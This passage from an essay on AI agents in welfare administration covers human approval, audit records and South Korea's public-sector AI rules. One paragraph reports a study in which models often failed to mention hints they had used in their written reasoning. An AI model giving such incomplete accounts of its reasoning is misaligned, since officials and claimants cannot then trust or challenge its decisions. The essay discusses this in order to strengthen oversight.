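This matters for benefits because one case often passes through several offices. Suppose a hospital's agent records that a mother lives alone, the registry's agent passes that on, and the benefit office's agent files the claim. Any of the three could catch a mistake in the note, but each could also leave the checking to the others.

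Suppose three agents check 1,000 incorrect notes in turn. If each catches 80 percent of the errors that reach it, 8 get through. If each catches only 30 percent because it relies on the others, 343 get through, more than the 200 that a single agent catching 80 percent would miss.

Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the whole team. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. For the mother's claim, the specification might require one agent, named in advance, to compare the hospital's note with the mother's own answer before anyone files. The agencies would still have to agree which of them answers to her if that check fails, since she can't lodge a complaint against a software agent.

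### The official who approves everything

Governments often promise that nothing the agent proposes will go ahead without a person's approval. An official who approves 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is enough to read the agent's summary but not the documents behind it.

Poland's experience is a warning against relying on staff to correct software's decisions. From 2014, its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. The digital rights group Panoptykon reported that clerks lacked time and feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. Some of the software's decisions may have been fine, but it is hard to believe that all the ones clerks left unchanged were.

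Approval may also become less reliable as agents improve. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If officials review an agent's work the same way, they will miss a much larger share of its errors when it is wrong once in a hundred cases than when it is wrong half the time. The better agent would still make far fewer errors overall, but the office shouldn't count on its staff to find them.

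Human review can work, though. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information of their own, such as what the caller had told them.

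An office that relies on human approval should measure how well officials catch mistakes, for example by adding files with known mistakes to each official's queue and counting how many the official sends back. Airports test their screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. If officials catch only a third of the planted mistakes, the office needs to give them fewer files or stop calling their approval a safeguard.

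### What a record has to hold

Some mistakes will get through, so people must be able to appeal. Suppose the agent files a mother's claim as a sole carer, and the office pays but says a year later that she was never entitled to the money. To appeal, she needs to know what the agent did and why, even if the office has since replaced the model.

An agent's own explanation isn't enough to establish why it made a decision. Researchers at Anthropic (Chen and colleagues, 2025) put hints in test questions and checked whether models that had used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did 39 percent of the time. Both are old models, but an office would need good evidence before treating a newer model's account as the true reason for a decision.

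A useful record contains things that another person can check:

- the documents the agent opened, in the version it saw, with the passage that supports each fact it used
- the rule it applied, as it stood on that date
- the version of the model and the instructions the office had given it
- every message between the agent and the mother, including any draft that she corrected
- each action it took, with the permission that allowed it
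- the name of the official who approved the result, and what was on that official's screen

With this, the mother can show that the hospital's note was out of date or that she had corrected the statement about her household before the agent filed it. The office can also find other people affected by the same fault.

In *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, Al Hammadi (2026) reports that Mike Horseman of the consultancy Deloitte said every action by an agent should be explainable and auditable, and that governments need clear rules on when a human has to approve. Deloitte has presented its own agents to the Abu Dhabi government, so it has an interest in making them seem controllable, but the advice is good.

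Keeping such a record conflicts with the argument for deleting an agent's notes quickly so that nobody can use them against the person. The office can meet both needs by keeping only what supported the decision, allowing access only for review, and deleting it when the last deadline for an appeal or recovery has passed.

### South Korea's standard for human responsibility

South Korea's Interior Ministry finalized an ethics standard for public-sector AI on 1 October 2026. It covers work that affects people's rights and daily lives, such as choosing who gets welfare, granting permits and predicting risks. People must make the final judgment and take responsibility for it even when an office uses AI, Newspim reports. Offices also need a supervision system that lets a person review the AI's judgment and intervene, and a way to put things right for people harmed by errors, according to 이데일리.

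A law in force since 28 August gives final authority and responsibility to the public body that uses the AI. This is better than making the individual official responsible. An official with 96 seconds per case would fit the researcher Madeleine Elish's description of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. If the public body is responsible, it has a reason to give its officials more time.

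The law is less clear about what a citizen can do. According to 이, the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, wants the law to spell out how a person can review and change an AI's judgment and how citizens can object or ask for a second look. The Service also criticises the law's new impact assessments, which have broad exemptions and take place mainly before a system starts. Such assessments would have done little about an error like HMRC's accidental five-year search of travel records.

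More detailed rules followed in November. One requires the ministry's new system for listing and publishing the AI services that public bodies use, according to 강 (2026), *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련*. Another is a design guide with 80 mandatory requirements and 19 recommended ones. A public AI must say that it is an AI, explain why it needs a piece of information and let the citizen decide whether to give it. People who don't want to use it must have another way to get help.

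The guide applies first to conversational services. 한 (2026) reports in *AI가 안내하고 국민이 선택한다…행안부, 공공 AI 서비스 기준 마련* that the ministry plans to extend it later to agents that judge and act by themselves. That order is understandable, because chatbots are what most offices have. But an agent that files a claim unprompted can do more harm than one that explains the claim badly, and the state is already expanding what its systems do for people.

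### Deciding, or gathering facts for a rule

An office can benefit from an agent's initiative without letting it decide anything. With the sole carer's benefit, for example, the agent could find the mother, ask her who lives with the child and since when, and enter her answers in a form. Ordinary software would then apply the law to those answers, as Austria's software does.

Using a fixed rule to apply the law removes one source of error. Suppose the claim depends on three facts, and the agent gets each fact right 97 percent of the time and would apply the law correctly 95 percent of the time. If the agent both gathers the facts and decides the claim, it is right in about 87 percent of cases (0.97³ × 0.95). If software applies the law instead, accuracy rises to about 91 percent. Most of the remaining errors are in the facts, and the mother can spot these far more easily than mistakes in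 legal reasoning. If she corrects two-thirds of them, the office is right about 97 percent of the time.

This arrangement also gives two mothers the same result if they give the same answers, whichever version of the model they spoke to. If the result is wrong, a court can tell whether the error came from the facts or the rule.

Someone has to write the rules as software first, and models can help with that too. Georgetown University's Beeck Center reported in 2025 that models did badly at turning American benefit policies straight into code, but did better when people broke the task into steps and checked each one. This checking happens once, before the software runs, so experts can spend days on it instead of seconds.

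The division is not clean, because many facts require judgment. If the father sleeps at the flat three nights a week, an agent that has to enter "yes" or "no" under "lives with partner" in effect decides the claim. The form needs a third answer, "unclear", which sends the case to an official with the mother's own description attached. The office should track how often the agent chooses "unclear", because an agent that almost never does is probably guessing.

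Some help can't work this way. A hardship grant may depend on whether a family's situation is "exceptional", which no list of fields captures. An agent could still notice the family, collect the bills and draft the case for the grant, leaving the decision to an official who has time to read it and perhaps call the family.
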